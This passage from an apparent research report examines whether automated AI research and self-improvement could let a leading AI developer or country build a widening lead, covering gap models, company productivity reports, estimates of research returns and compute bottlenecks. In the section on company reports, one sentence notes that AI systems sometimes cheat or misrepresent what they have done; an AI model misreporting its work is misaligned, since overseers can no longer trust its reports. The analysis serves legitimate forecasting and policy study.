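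The model has two blocs of countries and assumes that AI can do any job a person can. It tracks three gaps. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy, and the hardware gap, h, is how much more computing capacity it has. All three are logarithms of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means that the two are equal. They change each year as follows:

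- change in x = φ + λx × x + β × z
- change in z = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h)
- change in h = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

The first term in each line (φ, ξ or ψ) is a temporary head start, which fades after a set number of months. Each λ is the effect of a gap's current size on its own growth. A negative λ means the gap shrinks as the follower catches up; a λ of −0.14, for example, halves it in about five years. A positive λx means the leader's better AI helps the leader improve faster than the follower, which is how the model includes self-improvement.

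The other terms link the gaps to one another. A bloc that uses AI more widely learns more from using it (β), and better AI is easier to put to use (ρ). The leader can spend its extra income, y, on more hardware (μ). The term with τ applies only when z is larger than h, which means the leader doesn't have enough hardware to run all the AI it wants, and this holds deployment back. The leader then also learns only from the AI it can run, so h replaces z in the first line.

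Once the head start has faded, the λs and the links decide what happens. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only when both of these conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

Mathematicians call these the trace and determinant conditions. The trace condition means that the two gaps, taken together, erode on their own. The determinant condition means that this erosion is stronger than the loop between technology and deployment.

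The determinant condition can fail without any self-improvement. Suppose both gaps erode at 20% a year (λx and λz are −0.2), and each adds 0.9 times its own size to the other every year (β and ρ are 0.9). A technology gap of 1 would then sustain a deployment gap of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which would sustain a technology gap of about 20. Because this is larger than the original gap, neither gap can settle at a stable size. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

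A shortage of hardware weakens this loop but can start another, in which income buys hardware, hardware allows more use, and use improves the technology. When hardware is scarce and investors respond quickly, the determinant condition becomes λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ, and the trace condition becomes λx + λh + μ < 0. If capital responds slowly, the gaps take longer to show up in income, but a follower still falls further behind if the loop between technology and deployment is already unstable.

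### Checking the conditions

The RAND study illustrates its model with four sets of numbers that can be used to check the conditions directly. The table gives the trace with plentiful hardware, and then the left side of the determinant condition minus the right side. A negative determinant means the gaps widen.

| RAND's parameter set | Trace | Determinant, plentiful hardware | Determinant, scarce hardware | Result |
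|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.50 | +0.058 | +0.060 | Gaps close |
| Stable gap | −0.30 | −0.058 | +0.005 | Gaps close only if hardware is scarce |
| Development flywheel | −0.40 | −0.77 | −0.07 | Gaps widen |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 | Gaps widen |

The "stable gap" slowly closes when hardware is scarce. Half of it would remain after about 32 years, so it looks constant in a 20-year simulation. With the same parameter values but plentiful hardware, the gap would widen, so the follower gains on the leader only because the leader is short of hardware.

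A positive λx represents self-improvement. The "intelligence explosion" set has a λx of only 0.1, and the flywheel set has no such self-improvement, yet in the long run the leader pulls away from the follower at almost the same pace in both. The ratio between leader and follower squares about every five years in the explosion set, and about every four and a half years in the flywheel set once hardware becomes scarce. A ratio of 2 becomes 4, then 16, then 256. So the equations support the claim that a lead can widen a great deal without self-improvement. In the flywheel set, this takes values of β and ρ near the top of a range from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says that range has no empirical precedent.

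### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model with values drawn at random. He drew λx between −0.30 and 0.50, β and ρ between 0 and 1, and μ between 0.003 and 0.1. The deployment and hardware gaps always eroded on their own, at rates between 9% and 37% a year. He tested head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with capital responding quickly and with capital responding slowly. The published results total 4,000 20-year runs, with 500 for each of the eight combinations.

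In every combination, only 20% to 24% of the runs converged. Between 39% and 62% reached a hundredfold income gap within the 20 years. That is extreme, since a leader that started level with its follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The remaining runs diverged more slowly, and the leader's income ended on average just 30% above the follower's. A 30% gap is hardly decisive when the follower has 20 years to respond, but Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because the gap is still widening.

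A longer head start made the gaps larger but barely changed how many runs diverged. With fast capital, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% for a three-month head start to 62% for a two-year one, while the share that converged stayed near 20%.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through the loop from income to hardware, and only 2 through the development flywheel. The flywheel rarely produces a gap this large because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of hardware, and after that its growth depends on how much it can reinvest. Runs with a positive λx took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the others generally took longer.

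These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew each value uniformly from a wide range, as if every value in it were equally likely, and he says the results are not forecasts. Because deployment gaps always erode in these simulations, any positive λx breaks the determinant condition and makes the run diverge. λx ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in 62.5% of draws. Most of the divergence that the study reports therefore follows from the range Sytsma chose for λx.

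The other runs, of which there should be about 1,500, better show how far a lead can widen without self-improvement. The reported totals imply that a little over two-fifths of them diverged, but only 82, or about 5%, reached a hundredfold gap. Nearly four-fifths of the runs with a positive λx reached that gap. In this model, deployment and reinvestment often widen a lead by themselves but seldom produce a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

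Sytsma's upper limit on λx, 0.5, rests on one estimate and three assumptions. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, which is a continuous growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumed that automation makes this growth four times faster, that half of software progress matters for the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the speedup survives diffusion to the follower. Automation therefore adds 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year to the growth rate. Multiplying this by 0.5 and 0.25 gives 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.5.

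Sytsma cites no evidence for the assumption that a quarter of the speedup survives, although diffusion is what the two sides of this debate disagree about. If a tenth survived, the limit would be 0.21 and λx would be positive in about 41% of draws. If half survived, the limit would be 1.05 and λx would be positive in about 78%.

The conversion also has a problem. A leader that improves faster by a fixed amount adds a fixed amount to the logarithmic gap each year, as it does during the head start. But the term λx adds an amount proportional to the gap, so the leader gains more each year the further ahead it is. The two yearly gains are equal only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead.

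The growth model from earlier in this section gives a more direct estimate of λx. At 20 doublings a year and with r at 1.2, a leader gained about 0.7 of a doubling a year for every doubling it was ahead, so λx was about 0.7 before any copying. That is above Sytsma's upper limit. If r were 0.8 and a stayed at 0.3, the leader would at first lose about one doubling a year for every doubling it was ahead, so λx would be about −1. His lower limit is −0.30, which is twice the rate at which economists usually assume that industrial research goes out of date. Under his range, AI can make a lead widen faster, but leads still close at close to the old industrial pace. The follower would catch up in more runs if the range allowed for faster convergence.

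The study also keeps each λ constant during a run, however large the gaps become. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that catch-up might get stronger as the gap grows, for example if a follower that is further behind closes a larger share of the gap each year. In that case, a gap that would otherwise widen forever would level off at a very large size.

There is little evidence on whether AI developers behave like this. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), a study of public rankings of language models, found that developers' new models improved more in the skills where they lagged. But among developers whose previous models were equally good, it found no evidence that those with a stronger rival released stronger new models. Weak developers may catch up because they still have easy improvements to make, rather than because a strong rival gives them more to copy,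 though the study couldn't identify the cause. If easy improvements are the reason, followers catch up through diminishing returns, which an r above 1 would overcome.

### Can a follower stop the gap from widening?

Sytsma then asked whether a follower could still avoid a hundredfold gap if it acted once the leader's income was five times its own. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and reran them from the moment the gap passed fivefold, with some of the values changed. He tested two kinds of policy. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to expand its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through measures such as technical standards and government purchasing rules.

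Denial worked well against leads that did not depend on self-improvement. A weak version kept 30% of these runs below a hundredfold gap for the rest of the 20 years, a medium version 68% and a strong version 93%. Containment was much less effective, and even the strong version kept only 19% below that gap. These percentages are based on about 80 runs.

Where λx was positive, interventions rarely prevented a hundredfold gap. Strong denial prevented it in 12% of runs and otherwise delayed it by 1.3 years on average, while strong containment prevented it in fewer than 1%. Sytsma attributes this to the difference between the loops. Denial mostly acts on hardware and deployment, but a leader whose technology improves itself can keep pulling ahead without them.

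He also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-improvement, where strong denial prevented about 25% of hundredfold gaps if the follower acted early enough. It fits the runs without self-improvement less well, because strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points there, and using strong rather than weak denial made a threefold difference.

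The policies' failure against self-improvement also stems largely from how Sytsma modeled them. Medium denial lowered λx by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, but the positive values drawn for λx averaged 0.25, so in most of these runs λx stayed positive and the gap kept widening. To stop that, a follower would have to bring λx below zero, for instance by copying the leader's advances much faster, and none of the policies he tested changed λx by nearly that much.

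## Is the self-improvement loop strong enough to matter?

Automated research can widen a lead by speeding up AI progress once or by making it keep accelerating. Only the leading companies can measure either effect directly, so the evidence comes from their reports on their own work and from estimates of how past increases in research effort affected AI progress.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

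Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and writing code is only part of an engineer's job. If an engineer used to spend 40% of the week writing code and now does that part eight times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.5 times faster. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. The company benefited, but presumably it would never have paid someone to spend four years on the problem.

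In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with the model Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes low-value extras. The answers are self-estimates, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite an early 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

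Tests on research tasks measure what AI can do without relying on people's impressions of their own output. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In a longer project, a team of Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

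Both tasks gave Claude a score to improve, but much of research has no such score. To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared the proposal with what the researcher did. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when researchers chose badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. The rise from 51% is better evidence that its judgement is improving.

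According to Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development that Claude completes on its own, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026. This share measures automated research more closely than any count of code does, because an engineer who plans every function and has Claude type it out raises only Claude's share of the code.

In September 2026, OpenAI published its own account of how AI is accelerating its work. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI said it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on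 the road to self-improving AI*). It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July, OpenAI had also said that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure measures how much AI the company uses, and research output need not grow in proportion.

These systems still need a lot of checking. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent what they have done. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the research organisation tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

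### Estimating r from the history of software

Once AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating only while r stays above 1. Below 1 it slows down, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. To estimate r, they compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research effort had grown. Their central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They raised their overall guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures miss improvements made after training and entirely new abilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had more computing power every year during the period studied. These adjustments are about as large as the differences Eth and Davidson are trying to measure, and the final range includes values above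 and below 1. They still think a software intelligence explosion is at least decently likely if the stock of hardware stays fixed.

Even if r is below 1, so that each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last, self-improvement can give the leader a large advantage, though one that soon begins to shrink. For example, with r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in under a year. Suppose a follower automates its research four months after the leader and goes through the same doublings. The leader's software is about seven times as good as the follower's when the follower starts, but only about 2.4 times as good six months later.

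Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made more recent estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used the number of papers published in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing to approximate research effort, and compared these counts with estimates of how quickly each field's software had become more efficient. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% range of about 1.1 to 3.2 for language models and ranges that start at about 0.7 and 0.4 for the other two fields.

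Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that this data is weak. Counting only language papers misses some of the effort behind language models, which use, for example, a technique called residual connections that owes much to work on computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, and had to assume that the rate was constant.

Ho and Whitfill's second method uses OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If compute counts for two-thirds of the research input and people for one-third, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts r just under 1. This method leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outside researchers, whose numbers and compute probably grew more slowly, so the true r could be higher. Both methods also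 include the benefit of growing compute. Their correction for a fixed stock of chips brings all their estimates below 1.

Chan and colleagues add that the available estimates measure the cost of training a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends on the cost of running it. No one knows either how much a smarter AI is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius, in which case gains in ability would strengthen the loop more than the estimates suggest.

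### From r to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. In the previous section's growth equation, these estimates average 1.40 for a, the benefit of extra researchers, and 1.01 for b, the rate at which improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace. Nine doublings then take 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today.

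The calculation assumes full automation, a constant r and no shortage of compute or data. It also depends on a surprisingly high value of a, 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although people who work at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson and Houlden's central guess for a is 0.3. With that value and the same r, each doubling in software efficiency takes about 94% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about six years instead of a year and a half. The speed-up would also require 40 doublings, a trillionfold improvement, which may well be impossible on fixed hardware. So knowing that r is 1.4 isn't enough to tell whether the acceleration would take a year and a half or six years.

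In another way the calculation is conservative, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in pace when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher up to a day. At that rate OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But the first AI systems able to replace researchers may need much more computing. Eth and Davidson point out that if such a system needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of human thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

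The jump matters more than r in the first year or so. With Davidson and Houlden's central guess of an eightfold jump, progress is close to ten times today's pace on the first day. They hold compute constant in their simulations and compare the result with the recent pace of all AI progress, including progress from more chips. They conclude that progress over a whole year could easily be more than 3 times faster than that recent pace, and possibly more than 10 times, but not 30 times without a new paradigm.

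### Has the loop passed the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues set a test that companies could apply before they automate everything. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate if the number of staff and the amount of compute stopped growing. The answer depends on three numbers, which they multiply together:

- the return to research, which is the same quantity as r. They set it at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year.
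- the effect of efficiency on capability. They measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index and set it at 6.5.
- the effect of capability on research. This is the extra research effort that a company gets from one more point on the index, and it is the number nobody knows.

The product has to exceed 1, so the third number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

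For a rough estimate of the real figure, they used the 16 points that separate Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If researchers are now four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added about 9%. To reach 15% a point, researchers would have to be about ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean about 4% a point.

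The conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends on the return to research being 1. If it were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, the threshold would be about 8%, and a fourfold gain would already pass it. The average could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, each of those points would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them wrote in a note for METR that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

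A company could also pass the threshold and then fall back below it. If AI could reduce only half the cost of training a model, even cutting that half to zero would only halve the total. Other improvements soon reach a limit. For example, a program that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up came from that kind of task. A leader would pull ahead during such a spurt, but a follower that later automated the same tasks would get a spurt of its own.

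Forecasters disagree about how soon a large acceleration might come. In August 2025, before most of the automation described above, the median expert in a METR pilot study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor unaided.

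### Research that has to happen in order

A million researchers can't always finish a project a million times faster than one, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time to run. The standard growth equation leaves out these limits. As Ho and Whitfill point out, it implies that a company with unlimited AI researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Economists developed the equation for economies that grow by a few percent a year, but an automated AI company might multiply its research workforce many times over in a year.

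The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a different equation, in which the amount of research a company can usefully do at once depends on how good its software already is. Beyond that amount, extra researchers achieve little until the software improves. Progress can still speed up, but running a million more copies of the AI isn't enough to make it jump suddenly. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Trammell argued that this limit could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI had automated research.

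A company can partly get around the limit by making its AI researchers faster instead of more numerous. Eth and Davidson imagine a system that does a month's thinking in a day. That would shorten any chain of discoveries in which each step waits for a new idea, but it would help less when each step waits for an experiment.

### Judgement and data

Choosing which problems to work on is the part of research that AI companies have automated least. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but remains far behind them at choosing goals. The company argues that this matters less than it might seem because brilliant new ideas are rare in AI. Most of the time, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at that. If people spend their time setting directions, which is a few percent of the work,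 each of them can steer much more research.

That reply supports a large speed-up more than an accelerating one. If people still do 5% of the work at their old speed, research can go at most 20 times faster, however good the AI becomes at the rest. A twentyfold speed-up would be enough to turn a lag of a few months into a very large capability gap. But progress can keep accelerating only if people do a shrinking share of the work or get faster at their share. Anthropic thinks the human share may shrink, because models have often acquired abilities that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research triggers an explosion despite such bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

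Some sceptics doubt that AI will outperform people at anything by enough to transform a field. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that current AI is getting more reliable at many tasks without becoming superhuman at narrow ones. On this view, AI will be much better than people at finding bugs, but software will still face largely the same constraints. The 52-fold speed-up is evidence against the claim about narrow tasks, at least for one such task. The claim that the constraints will remain is harder to refute, because Anthropic has published far more about how its researchers work than about how much faster its models improve as a result.

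Another sceptical argument is that a lack of high-quality training data could hold AI back, a possibility for which Cunningham and colleagues cite Ege Erdil, among others. They also quote an argument that most apparent progress in algorithms has been progress in data. By one forecast, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. The reply is that AI systems can produce their own training data wherever a computer can check their answers, as in mathematics and programming. AI research largely fits that description, since an AI agent can make a change and quickly see whether a model trains faster. Data could remain scarce in biology, where a test may need a physical experiment.

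### Training runs and the length of a generation

A large training run can take three months or more. If each AI system has to train its successor from scratch, a company with unlimited AI researchers still has to wait for the run to finish.

Eth and Davidson answer that companies can improve a model without retraining it, such as by changing the software around it. Companies can also shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company can cut a run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. Companies have a strong reason to shorten runs when progress is fast, because a model that takes three months to train may be out of date by the time it is ready. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

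Most models of self-improvement treat progress as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In those models, an r above 1 leads to infinite capability at a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proves that this can't happen if AI improves in steps, unless the length of the steps approaches zero quickly enough. He calls the time taken by one trip around the loop the generation time. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, capability stays finite at every date, no matter how much each generation adds.

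Finite growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose an AI starts at level 2, and each three-month generation adds the square of the current level. In nine months, it goes from 2 to 6 to 42 to 1,806. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity in about six weeks. Ord's result rules out reaching infinity, but a leader that goes from 2 to 1,806 could still leave a follower far behind.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall anywhere near zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions and tools, can take seconds, but they cover only a small part of what makes an AI better, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Better training methods take months, and new chip-making machines can take decades. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while automation shortened the generations, then settle into steady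 growth at a much faster rate, and eventually level off. During the steady phase, a follower that stayed the same number of months behind would face a large capability gap, but the ratio of the leader's capability to its own would no longer grow.

If each generation takes three months, a leader four months ahead is only one or two generations ahead, so its advantage depends mainly on how much each generation adds. Millions of AIs doing research could find many more improvements during each training run than people do now, and the leader could put all of them into its next model. The capability gap would then widen even if training runs took as long as they do today. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, and he considers this one of the dangers of pursuing self-improvement.

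## Does the leader's share of the world's compute cap its lead?

People who expect hardware to limit an AI lead may mean either of two things. The first is that research stalls when a company can't get more compute for experiments, however many AI researchers it runs. This would slow self-improvement for every company, including the leader. The second is that a company with a small share of the world's compute can't outpace everyone else combined. This depends on who has the chips, and it could be true even if AI researchers hardly needed experiments.

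### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of experiments?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and an AI company responds by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company with enough researchers can manage with few experiments, for instance by designing each one more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon lack the compute to test their ideas.

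Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, built this into the standard growth equation. Where the equation normally has research labour alone, they put a combination of labour, L, and compute for experiments, K:

research input = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. Suppose the weights are equal and a company gets 100 times as much labour but no new chips. If σ is 2, its research input rises about 30-fold, and more labour would raise it further. If σ is 0.5, its research input almost doubles, but no amount of labour could make it double fully.

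The value of σ therefore changes what an explosion on fixed hardware requires. If σ is above 1, the returns to research effort, r, only have to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ). Whitfill cites a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If γ is compute's share of that spending, r would have to exceed about 2.4, which is more than any of the central estimates he and Ho made for Epoch AI. If σ is below 1, a high r isn't enough, and progress accelerates without limit only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

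The estimate of σ comes from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data cover headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute each company used for training. As compute got cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting σ of 2.58 implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

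Their other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may learn little from a small test about a model thousands of times larger, so a company might need experiments close in size to its biggest training runs. This version gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

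The same data support opposite conclusions because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Training runs grew so fast that one experiment at that scale became more expensive even relative to wages. Meanwhile, the companies' spending on compute grew relative to their spending on staff. If we treat them as buying compute, which was getting cheaper, this shift means compute was replacing staff, but if we treat them as buying large experiments, which were getting more expensive, they probably couldn't do without them.

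Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The first attributes the growth in compute per employee to falling prices, although the companies were also scaling up because bigger models worked better. The second has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption holds constant the number of large experiments each company could run, which the second estimate is supposed to track. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The ratio may not even have been a third in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to research and experiments, not final training runs.

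Whitfill and Wu's first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which moved it from substitutes (above 1) to complements (below 1). With data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a margin of error that included 1. They still describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran.

### How low is the speed limit?

Even if compute and labour are complements, the limit may be too high to matter for a long time. Tom Davidson makes this case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculated how much faster software could improve if a company had unlimited AI researchers and only today's chips. With equal weights on labour and compute, the limits are:

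| σ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |

Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If the estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing applied to AI research, it would limit that research to about six times its present speed. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 0.89 would allow more than 300 times the present speed.

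Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They come from settings where the amount of labour per machine varied about twofold, while self-improvement could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one. AI researchers also have options that a factory lacks, such as testing an idea at a smaller scale or stopping a failing experiment early. Davidson thinks it is implausible that compute would limit the speed-up to less than tenfold, and that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of compute would make little difference until AI had increased research labour about 100,000-fold.

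If better software makes training twice as efficient, a company can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same compute. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and that their number stays the same because efficiency gains improve the experiments and the largest runs equally. Davidson answers that the world could run far fewer such experiments in 2025 than ten years earlier, because training runs had grown much faster than the total supply of compute, yet software progress had not slowed.

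That history is weaker evidence than it looks, because the largest training runs were growing the whole time. Chan and colleagues point out that some software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Some of the past decade's software progress may therefore have depended on growing hardware. But researchers already predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this.

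Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and nobody has since resolved the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of self-improvement, leaves the compute needed for experiments to future research. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The answer could also change as research scales up. Whitfill suggests that σ might start above 1 and later fall below it, in which case progress would accelerate for a while and then fizzle.

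Limited compute could slow the leader's research and still leave it with a large lead. In the earlier example of a follower four months behind, the leader's software would be 16 times as efficient as the follower's even if automated research ran at six times the old pace instead of ten. Compute would have to limit research much more severely than manufacturing estimates imply to keep that gap small.

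### Who has the compute

Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that first shipped in 2022. It estimates that the five American developers with the most compute were using these amounts at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
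| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The world had roughly 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI was therefore using 10% to 15% of the total, and the five developers together were probably using less than half. Much of the rest was probably running smaller companies' models, recommendation systems and AI for images, biology or robots.

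No developer has more compute than its rivals combined. The other four in the table together had about 2.5 times as much as OpenAI. A leader also can't devote all its compute to research unless it stops serving customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025.

These shares can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's AI compute was growing 2.6-fold a year as of November 2026. At that rate, more than 60% of the compute in use at the end of a year was added during that year, so whoever gets the new chips will soon have most of the compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's, and Anthropic's was probably growing even faster.

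In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They could not keep growing at that pace, because they would then be using nearly all the chips the industry could make. Companies were already on course to spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI hardware in 2026, and keeping up fourfold growth from there would mean more than doubling that spending every year.

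### How unequal compute changes a lag

Once AI does the research, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute can run a fifth as many AI researchers of the same quality. Under the growth equation, the follower's research then goes 5^a times more slowly than the leader's did at the same level of software, where a measures how much extra research labour helps. The follower therefore takes 5^a times as long to make the same progress.

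Suppose the leader takes 12 months to reach some level of software and the follower starts four months after the leader does. If a is 0.5, the follower needs 12 × 5^0.5, or about 27 months. It finishes about 31 months after the leader began, so its lag has grown from 4 months to 19. On the day the leader finishes, the follower has been working for eight months and has reached the point that the leader passed in its fourth month.

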